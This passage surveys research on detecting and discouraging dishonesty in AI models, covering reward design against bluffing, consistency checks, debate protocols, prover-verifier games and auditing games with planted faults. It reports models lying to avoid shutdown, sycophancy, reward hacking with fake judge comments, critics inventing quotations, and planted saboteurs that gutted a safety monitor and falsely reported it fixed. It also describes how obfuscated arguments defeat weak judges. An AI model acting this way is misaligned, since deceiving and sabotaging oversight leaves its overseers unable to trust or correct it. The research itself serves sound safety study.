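The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives eight answers about a buggy program. Four are bluffs, which earn an average reward of b = 0.3. The other four offer counterexamples, three of which work. If working counterexamples earn an average of r = 0.6, the four counterexamples average 0.45, so training favours them over bluffs. If r is 0.3, they average only 0.225 and training favours bluffs. The simple prediction is that the model should stay honest if pr/b is greater than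 1, where p is the fraction of counterexamples that work.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They used the Python task, but their main task was a logic task in which the model reads some facts and rules and says whether a conclusion follows. A proof certifies that it follows, and a full list of everything that can be derived certifies that it doesn't. They could have required certificates for both verdicts, but they deliberately gave a reward of b for an unproved "it follows" to imitate the verdict "correct", which can't be proved.

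A run counted as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where it could bluff, and as having survived if it did so in at least 60%. In seven combinations of task and model, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Six of the seven also had a pr/b value between 0.60 and 0.95 at which every run collapsed. Most of these results come from a single run at each ratio.

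The Python results show that the simple rule leaves something out. The table gives the percentage of each kind of program that the two models judged correctly at the end of training, which was step 200 for Phi-3.5 at a ratio of 1.25 and step 100 for the other runs:

| pr/b | Qwen coder, buggy programs | Qwen coder, correct programs | Phi-3.5, buggy programs | Phi-3.5, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
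| Before training | 66 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 49 | 94 |
| 2.00 | 74 | 79 | 66 | 78 |
| 3.00 | 93 | 45 | 87 | 52 |

At 1.25, the Qwen model's score on buggy programs first fell to zero and then began to climb. The correct programs caused the fall. Training rewards the model for calling them correct, and this makes it more likely to call buggy programs correct too. The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

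p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW₀c/(W₁b).

Let h be the probability that the model calls a program buggy. W₁ is the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs, and W₀ is the same sum over the correct ones, so each is largest when h is near 1/2. The success rate p̃ is the average of p with the same weights. On a correct program, the right verdict earns c more reward than the wrong one, and s measures how strongly training on one kind of program affects verdicts on the other. In the Python task, c equals b. If s is about 1 and the model's verdicts are equally uncertain for both kinds of program, κ is about 1, and an attempt has to be worth twice as much as a bluff. As h approaches 0 or 1 on the correct programs, W₀ shrinks, κ falls and honesty can recover.

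At a ratio of 3, the reward for finding bugs was so high that the models also erred in the other direction, calling about half of the correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 2, Phi ended almost where it had started, and the Qwen model recognised somewhat more bugs. A well-chosen reward kept these models from learning to bluff, but it didn't make them much more honest.

In a third task, with school mathematics problems, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and the safe reply, "I don't know", scored zero. The same reasoning gives a limit of λ = p/(1 − p), or about 2.3 for a model that solved 70% of the problems. Two runs with a much harsher penalty taught the model to claim ignorance on almost every problem, but a run with a penalty slightly above the limit did not.

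### Why better proofs mean less bluffing

An attempt earns as much reward as a bluff, on average, only if r is at least b/p. A model that finds a working counterexample half the time needs a reward of 2b, and one that succeeds 90% of the time needs only about 1.1b. The weaker model may correctly suspect a bug and still do better by saying "correct", because it can't find an input that proves the bug exists.

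In the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a reward only for valid certificates, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then trained it with r/b at 1.39 and rewarded unproved claims again. The model survived in all three runs, with 78% to 82% honest verdicts at the end. Without the earlier training, the same model survived in none of three runs. The increase in p raises pr/b from 0.92 to 1.07, as the rule requires. But the earlier training had also reduced κ, so better proofs may not be the only reason the model survived.

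A control experiment separates the effect of getting better at finding proofs from the effect of the reward's size. Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that gave a reward of r for any honest verdict with probability p, whether or not its certificate was valid. The two rewards were equal on average at the start, but the lottery gave the model no reason to improve its certificates. When pr/b started at 0.95 on easier logic problems, honesty survived in all four runs with the checker, at 68% to 85%, and collapsed in all four with the lottery. The checker had raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, enough to take pr/b above 1. A model just below the threshold can therefore stay honest if its proofs improve before it stops attempting them, which is the race in the paper's title. When pr/b started at 0.80, honesty collapsed in every run even with the checker.

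So far, "honest" has meant giving the right verdict on a buggy program or an underivable conclusion. This measures whether the model's statement is true, not whether the model believes it. A model that had forgotten how to recognise bugs would get the same score as one that was hiding them. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore examined ten collapsed models from the easier logic task with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, which they had fitted before training and left unchanged. Given one conclusion that followed and one that didn't, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. However, its scores had shifted so far that, with the original cutoff, it classed 55% to 98% of the underivable conclusions as derivable. The results are good evidence that the models kept the information needed to tell the conclusions apart, but weaker evidence that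 they still believed the right answer.

Some claims, such as "I have told you everything I found" or "I wasn't trying to mislead you", have no certificate. For these, the success rate p is zero, so no value of r can make an attempt worthwhile, and rewarding the claim itself rewards liars and honest models alike. Even a valid certificate shows only that a claim is true, not that the model believes it, though the belief often matters less once the truth is known.

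A parasite could help with the claims in between. It could search for failing inputs in programs that the model calls correct, and the system could withhold b when the parasite found one. If the parasite caught a share q of the bluffs, a bluff would be worth (1 − q)b on average. With b at 0.3 and p at 0.735, catching half of them would lower the r required by the simple rule from 0.41 to 0.20. As in Hillis's experiment, the parasite would propose inputs, and running the program would confirm each failure. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't try this, and a model might learn to bluff only about bugs that the parasite couldn't find.

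### Asking more than once

When a claim has no certificate, an evaluator can still ask the model about it in several ways. Two incompatible answers can't both be true, so the evaluator can detect a problem without knowing which answer is wrong. But a contradiction may come from confusion rather than dishonesty, and this method will miss a falsehood that the model repeats consistently.

*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) uses a guessing game that can reveal when a model has given a false answer. The model secretly picks an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and answers some general questions about it. The program then copies the conversation once for each object and asks each copy whether that object was the one picked. No copy can see the others' replies. If they all say no, at least one answer is false, because the model had to pick an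 object from the list.

When the instructions said nothing about losing, none of the three models denied every object. When they said the model would lose if it admitted to its object, but attached no penalty to losing, Gemini-2.5-Flash denied every object in 1.28% of games and Qwen-3-235B in 0.32%. When losing meant being shut down, the rates rose to 26.72% for Gemini and 42.00% for Qwen. GPT-4o never denied every object. The jump from almost zero makes simple confusion an unlikely explanation. But there were only ten lists, and the roughly 300 games in each condition mostly repeated them in different orders, so the percentages are less precise than they look. The check also misses other lies, such as picking the apple but admitting only to the pear, so GPT-4o's zero doesn't show that it was honest.

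*Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2025) gives a better measure of how many lies a second question would miss. The researchers told models to deceive the user and keep their story straight, then gave them 600 trivia, translation and arithmetic questions. They counted an answer as a lie if it was wrong and the same model got the question right without the instruction. After each lie, the model did an unrelated task and then answered a follow-up question on the same matter as the lie.

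Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 lied readily the first time but lied again in only 7% to 8% of the follow-ups, and even then their two answers often disagreed. At most about 5% of their lies would have passed a consistency check. OpenAI's o1 lied again in 91.12% of the follow-ups, and 75.36% of those second lies agreed with the first, so about 69% of its lies (the product of the two rates) would have passed the same check. When GPT-4o lied twice, its answers agreed up to 87.61% of the time.

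Consistency checks therefore work well against models that are bad at lying. The models tested all date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at lying consistently. The experiment also followed up only on lies, so it doesn't measure how often an honest model would contradict itself and cause a false alarm.

People seem to trust the method of asking two AI agents the same questions more than it deserves. In *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned two agents to find the deceptive one, and in 64.8% of sessions they asked both largely the same questions. The overlap between the questions was almost the same when players chose correctly (0.56) as when they didn't (0.52).

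A similar limit applies to models that deliberately do badly on tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looks for unusual patterns of right and wrong answers, and catches models that underperform only on selected questions. A model that underperforms on everything produces a largely normal pattern. An evaluator can detect the drop by comparing the model's overall score with its genuine ability, but this requires an honest baseline.

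Comparing different models can be more informative than questioning one model repeatedly. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which scores a model's answer by how much it helps to predict other models' answers. The study tested these scores against known labels of honest and deceptive behaviour. An ordinary model judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was 100 times larger, and improved as more models took part. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports a similar preliminary result. A model with 0.6 billion parameters identified deceptive GPT-5 answers better by measuring how well different solutions fitted together than by judging them directly. These results are evidence that an evaluator can detect some dishonesty without knowing the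 truth, although a falsehood shared by most of the models could still score well.

Using consistency as a training reward is riskier, because a model can satisfy it by making its falsehoods consistent. *Position* (2026), which argues for such training, accepts that consistency alone doesn't guarantee honesty but expects consistent models to be easier to oversee. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on models they had first trained to misbehave. One of the faults was sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. For example, a user says the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, and the model confirms it, though the answer is 6.

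Consistency training reduced reward exploitation in 63% of runs but reduced sycophancy in only 25%. Africa and Mani suggest that the models exploited rewards in many ways, while their flattery followed a fixed template and so was already consistent. As a control, they retrained some models on the models' own answers without selecting for consistency. This also reduced reward exploitation but left sycophancy almost unchanged. One consistency method, in which the model revises its own draft, raised sycophancy by 7.8 percentage points.

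Consistency may not be the only cause, since choosing answers with a separate reward model produced the same pattern. The increase in sycophancy occurred mainly in models that hadn't already been trained to follow instructions, and averaged almost zero in models that had. Africa and Mani didn't test models that deceive deliberately, but they expect deliberate deception to be stable as well.

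## Debate before a weaker judge

Questioning a model about its own claims mostly catches the lies it tells badly. An opposing model with the same abilities might catch more, because it could work out where a claim goes wrong and direct the judge there. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models this way. Debate is the closest proposal to Hillis's parasites for claims that nobody can check directly, since the opponent is rewarded for finding and exposing a flaw. A person or a weaker model still has to decide whether the flaw is real, but that should be a much smaller question than whether the whole claim is true.

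The protocol has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, for example the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and both train to win as often as possible.

### From a hundred numbers to one

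Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater, Alice, says that there are 26 primes up to 100. The true number is 25, but she has wrongly included 91, which is 7 × 13. The judge doesn't want to check a hundred numbers, so Alice has to split the range in two and give a count for each part. If the two counts add up to her wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, says which one is wrong, and she splits that part again.

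| Range in dispute | Alice's counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (26 primes) | 1–50: 15; 51–100: 11 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 (11) | 51–75: 6; 76–100: 5 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 (5) | 76–88: 2; 89–100: 3 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 (3) | 89–94: 2; 95–100: 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 (2) | 89–91: 2; 92–94: 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 (2) | 89–90: 1; 91: 1 | 91 |

The judge only has to do six additions and check whether 91 is prime. For the numbers up to a million, 20 splits would be enough. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had to dispute a correct count every time, and the last check would have shown he was wrong.

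Debate could also help certify sorting networks, a task with no known general shortcut. If a strong opponent has every incentive to find a list the network fails to sort and can't, the judge has some evidence that none exists. Irving and colleagues show that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited ability and play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

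In practice, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This requires the opponent to find the flaw and the judge to recognise it when it is pointed out. Irving and colleagues regard both as open questions. They worry, for instance, that people will keep believing what they already believed, or that a dispute over a long proof will end at a step full of terms the judge has never seen.

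Their one experiment with trained judges avoided most of these difficulties. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. Two debaters who could see the whole image then each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. The debaters could supply the information the judge lacked, and neither could lie about a pixel.

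### Errors that neither side can find

Bob could find the wrong half of each range because he could count primes himself. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with an error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing a factor. Suppose Alice says the number is prime and splits her claim in two: no number from 2 up to some X divides it, and no number between X and its square root does. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would need to know roughly where the smaller factor lies. If he could keep identifying the false claim as the ranges narrowed, he could factor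 the number. Alice can make this argument without knowing which claim is false.

If Bob guesses, he has a one in two chance of picking the false half at each split, so his chance of picking it 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If he picks a true half once, the debate ends at a true statement and Alice wins.

The judge can't take Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. The judge would raise false alarms by always believing him and give false passes by never believing him.

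Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might see through the RSA argument, because factoring is known to be hard. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. Honest arguments also took about 30 steps, with less than half of the reasoning spelled out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side. The dishonest debater's method was to add a relevant-sounding subclaim that had about an even chance of being true if the main answer was false, argue from it, and repeat. After enough repetitions, some subclaims would be false, and false assumptions can support almost any conclusion.

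They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn it. This is a serious objection to the central claim because it applies even when both debaters are equally able and know that the argument's conclusion is wrong.

One way around the problem is to have the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that require this, in which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent who can use exponentially many. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when its own reasoning was short.

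### Asking for odds instead of errors

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. He doesn't have to find the error, only to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his own probability for the answer.
2. Alice breaks her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
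3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that subclaim up in turn, and they continue until the judge can settle what is left.

In each round, the protocol compares Bob's earlier probability for the disputed claim with the one his new estimates imply. In the last round, it compares his probability with the judge's verdict. Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she predicted its direction, and loses if she got the direction wrong.

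Suppose Alice again claims that a composite number is prime, and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. One range contains the smaller factor, but nobody knows which. Bob says that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false, so each is 90% likely to be true. Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low. If the judge could settle it immediately, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the other time:

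0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She can do better only if she has some idea where the factor is, because hiding the error from Bob doesn't help her if it is also hidden from her.

Now suppose that the number really is prime and a dishonest Bob gives the same odds. Alice gains 0.1 whichever range she picks, but Bob's estimates imply that her main claim is certainly false. Small errors about each range let him be completely wrong about the main claim for only a small penalty. The protocol therefore needs arguments in which small errors in the subclaims cause only a small error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For the ten ranges, ρ is 10, and it grows with the number of ranges. By contrast, suppose Alice claims that most studies find a drug effective,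 and two thirds of them do. A quarter of these positive findings would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

If an argument has d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. Against a suitable Bob, whatever her strategy, Alice can earn no more than that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Training should therefore favour correct answers. With three levels, 1/ρ^(d+1) is 1/256 when ρ = 4 but 1/10,000 when ρ = 10, so less stable arguments give a much weaker training signal.

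The guarantee for honest answers holds only if Alice knows the truth of every subclaim and has a stable argument. If every argument she can find is unstable, she loses even when she is right. The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting wrong ones. That is usually safer, but it means the protocol makes precise, more than it overturns, Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that long arguments can be trusted if they survive a few errors. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking software.

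The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof uses the true answers to construct a suitable Bob, so it shows that one exists but not that training would find one. The judge must also be right about the final subclaim. The July 2026 version corrects a faulty definition of stability used in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave tests with language models to future work.

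### Judges who can see the whole problem

Experiments with simpler debates have had mixed results, and one likely reason is that some judges lacked information while others lacked ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) contrasts two earlier studies. In Khan and colleagues (2024), debate helped judges answer questions about passages that only the debaters could read. Debate had little or no effect on the mathematics, programming and logic problems in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), where weaker judges could read the whole problem but lacked ability.

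Elasky and colleagues tested judges of the second kind. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy, the critic, chose whether to agree with the solution. A weaker judge who could see the problem, the solution and their arguments then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, called consultancy, the first model defended its solution and there was no critic. The table gives the change in the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution for themselves:

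| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

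With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, debate lowered the judge's false-pass rate by 7 to 10 points and left false alarms roughly unchanged. The critics in these pairs were better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to show whether the critic's ability or the judge's failure to check mattered more.

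The critic's first statement accounted for nearly all the benefit. Removing the later rounds in the successful pairs left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. So these debates worked mainly as a good second opinion and provide little evidence that judges benefit from a dispute that narrows step by step.

People may benefit from debate more than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about little-known technologies. The judges lacked expertise, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left more room for improvement,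 and its final accuracy was not far above that level. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate did not consistently improve the accuracy of model judges in the same study. GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues told Sonnet to hold a false belief about the topic, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%.

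An adversarial format may be a problem for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together. When the models were GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate with stronger judges.

### Training against a critic

The debaters in those recent experiments did not learn from the judge's decisions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which they do. One model both solves competition-style mathematics problems and criticises the solutions. A weaker judge, which never changes, reads each solution and critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If a share r of the votes favours the solution, the solver's reward is r and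 the critic's is 1 − r. The judge sees each problem in full but can solve only about two thirds of them itself. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to persuade the judge with wrong answers, as Zhou's did, partly by inserting comments written to look like the judge's own. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the answer key itself reached 77.3%. Avoiding the decline matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

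The judge was fallible and the critic changed with the solver, yet the result was better on an outside anchor. This is evidence against a strict version of the claim that changing evaluators need reliable verdicts. Preliminary runs with critics that didn't learn did no better than training without a critic, which suggests that the critic's changes mattered, though Kenton and colleagues say little about those runs. They also cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026), who selected the best of several critiques instead of training on them. In that experiment, having a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

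The critic also had a strong incentive to mislead. It received the same reward for a false alarm as for a real error, and this reward overrode instructions to confirm correct solutions. Late in training it rarely conceded, although about three quarters of the answers were right. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge.

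They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations and falsely accuse the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. Later rounds of debate can therefore help during training, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

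A similar experiment on easier problems, by Wells and colleagues (2026), was less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Both experiments used mathematics problems, which a judge can at least try to solve. A judge of advice or research plans may find it much harder to tell a real objection from an invented one.

### Training the judge as well

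The judge in these debates stays as fallible as it was at the start, whereas a prover-verifier game trains the judge too. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a small model, the verifier, learns to tell right from wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. One prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and another for wrong solutions that it accepts. The verifier then trains on solutions from both. The second prover acts as a parasite on the verifier, which learns what to reject from the wrong solutions it had accepted.

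Training a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow can reduce its accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) cites an accuracy of 60% for a model trained this way and 80% for one trained only to be correct. It proposes having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form the checker can follow, and reports no loss of accuracy with this arrangement.

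The training needs an answer key to reward both provers and to correct the verifier's mistakes. Without one, nobody could distinguish a wrong solution that fooled the verifier from a right one that convinced it. This restricts the training to questions with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues leave training with few or no known answers to future work.

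## Evaluators trained where the answer is known in advance

The verifier in a prover-verifier game can learn from school mathematics problems because someone has already solved them. When a property is hard to define, a developer can sometimes get an answer key by creating the cases. For example, a music school that wants to test a piano tuner can loosen one string before he arrives. The staff know which string they loosened, so they don't need a better ear than his or a definition of good tuning. They can mark his report exactly, whatever order he plays the keys in. However, the test measures only how well he detects loosened strings, and he might still miss a cracked soundboard.

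### Real and generated images

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) used this idea to train a program that makes images. Nobody could give a computer a usable definition of a realistic photograph, so they trained two neural networks against each other. The generator, G, is the host and turns random numbers z into an image. The discriminator, D, is the moving evaluator. It receives an image x and estimates the probability that x came from a collection of real images. The computer records where every image came from, so it can correct D after each mistake.

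D trains to maximise the following quantity, and G trains to minimise it:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first average is over real images and the second over generated ones. If D gives every real image a probability of 0.9 and every generated image 0.2, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If D cannot distinguish the two and gives every image 0.5, V is −log 4, or about −1.39.

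Let p(x) be how often an image x occurs among the real images, and g(x) how often it occurs among the generated ones. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + g(x)].

Substituting this into V gives −log 4 + 2·JSD(p, g), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when it reproduces the real distribution exactly, and even a perfect discriminator then does no better than chance.

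This formula rewards the generator for matching the collection, whatever the collection contains. Suppose 30% of the real photographs are blurred and the generator makes only sharp ones. The best discriminator gives a sharp image a probability of 0.7/(0.7 + 1), or 0.41, of being real, and a blurred image a probability of 1, because only real photographs are blurred. The generator can improve its score by blurring some of its images, and it scores best when it blurs 30% of them. This suits someone who wants typical snapshots, but not someone who wants good photographs. If the collection held doctors' answers instead, the same training would reward a model for repeating the doctors' mistakes as often as they make them.

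The generator could also pass the test just by memorising the training images, since a copy of a real photograph looks exactly like a real photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues checked for this by printing some generated images next to the most similar training images.

The discriminator has to change at the right speed. Early in training it can reject generated images with near certainty, and the generator then learns almost nothing, much like Cartlidge's hosts when they lost every contest. Goodfellow and colleagues dealt with this by training the generator G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). When the discriminator D gives a generated image a 1% probability of being real, a small rise in the log-odds changes log D(G(z)) about 99 times as much as log(1 − D(G(z))). If the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator, it may turn many different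 random inputs into the same image.

So a changing evaluator can work without a definition of its target. The discriminator often misclassifies images, but training can correct it because the source of each image is recorded, and the generated images it mistakes for real ones become training examples. Zhou's judge had no such record to correct it. The proof that the generator ends up copying the data also assumes unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, which real networks don't achieve.

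### Faults that researchers plant

Researchers can use the same approach for properties of a language model, such as whether it has a hidden objective. In an auditing game, they train the model to have one, so they know the answer, and ask an auditor who doesn't know it to investigate.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit its scoring and conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. People can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer, so later experiments used language models as auditors. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* reports that an agent in one of these experiments identified the root cause of a model's misbehaviour in 10% to 13% of investigations, and that combining the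 findings of several investigations raised this to 42%.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing programs that only appear to solve impossible problems. To instil each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that showed it and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which it had appeared. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. This gave 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, training data and concealment method.

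The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write instructions for the model, hold conversations with it and follow up on anything odd. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model compared these guesses with the description of what the researchers had planted. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Investigations that found the behaviour |
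|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, many prompts at once | 58.0% |

The auditor can adapt freely because only its final conclusion is scored. Hillis's parasites were rewarded for each failure, so each failure had to be judged correctly. The auditor earns nothing for a suspicious reply and has to work out what the reply means. It can ask a leading question, get a misleading answer and then revise its conclusion without penalty.

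The adjustment towards honesty shows why this is useful. Models often responded to it by confessing to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. A parasite rewarded for extracting confessions would have been rewarded for these too, but in this game they only wasted the auditor's time.

The verdict is slightly less exact than it was for sorting, because a language model has to decide whether a guess matches the planted behaviour. This is much easier than deciding whether a model has a hidden fault at all, because there is a written answer to compare against. A bigger weakness is that the auditor gets ten guesses and loses nothing for wrong ones. Every model in the collection also has a planted behaviour, so the score doesn't measure how often the auditor would report a fault in a sound model.

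Developers could use the same score as a training reward, but they would need new behaviours for the final test. An auditor trained on these 14 could name ten at random without asking any questions and be right 71% of the time, which would beat the best result in the table. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't train their auditor on the behaviours, but they used six of them to develop its tools.

### An audit that included sound models

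Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested for false accusations as well as missed faults. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, the company that develops it. When someone asked one of these models to repair a crashing safety monitor, it deleted the patterns the monitor used to detect deception and reported the problem as fixed. Two other versions had no planted sabotage. Both had trained on internal company material, and one had also trained on documents about how Claude should behave, so an auditor couldn't identify the saboteurs from signs of extra training alone.

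An automated agent used about 700 starting instructions to produce roughly 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to study the results, and he classified all five models correctly. He found explicit examples of sabotage, and put its probability above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each sound model. Random guessing would classify all five correctly only one time in 32.

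The agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its summary and scores. It had usually noticed the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it combined the results from thousands of conversations, many of which contained other strange behaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The problem was therefore mostly in how the agent summarised its evidence, and more test conversations would not necessarily have solved it.

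This was an easy version of the task, as Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge. They hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and the sabotage sometimes spread to work unrelated to Anthropic, where the agent could also find it. But the sound models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. With better-behaved models for comparison, the average scores alone would have been enough to identify the saboteurs.

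### From planted faults to natural ones

An auditor that finds planted faults may be detecting traces of the planting. The most successful tool in AuditBench had the model continue plain text, but most of its success came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Among these models, it found the behaviour in 86.6% of investigations when the concealment training was milder and 82.6% when it was stronger. The overall rate was 58.0%, so the rate for models that had learned from conversations must have been about 31%. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault may reproduce them when asked to continue a text, but no such documents would exist for a fault that nobody intended.

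Treutlein and colleagues found a similar trace. When they had one saboteur continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities. They suggest that this may have come from its training examples, which another model had written under instructions to commit sabotage.

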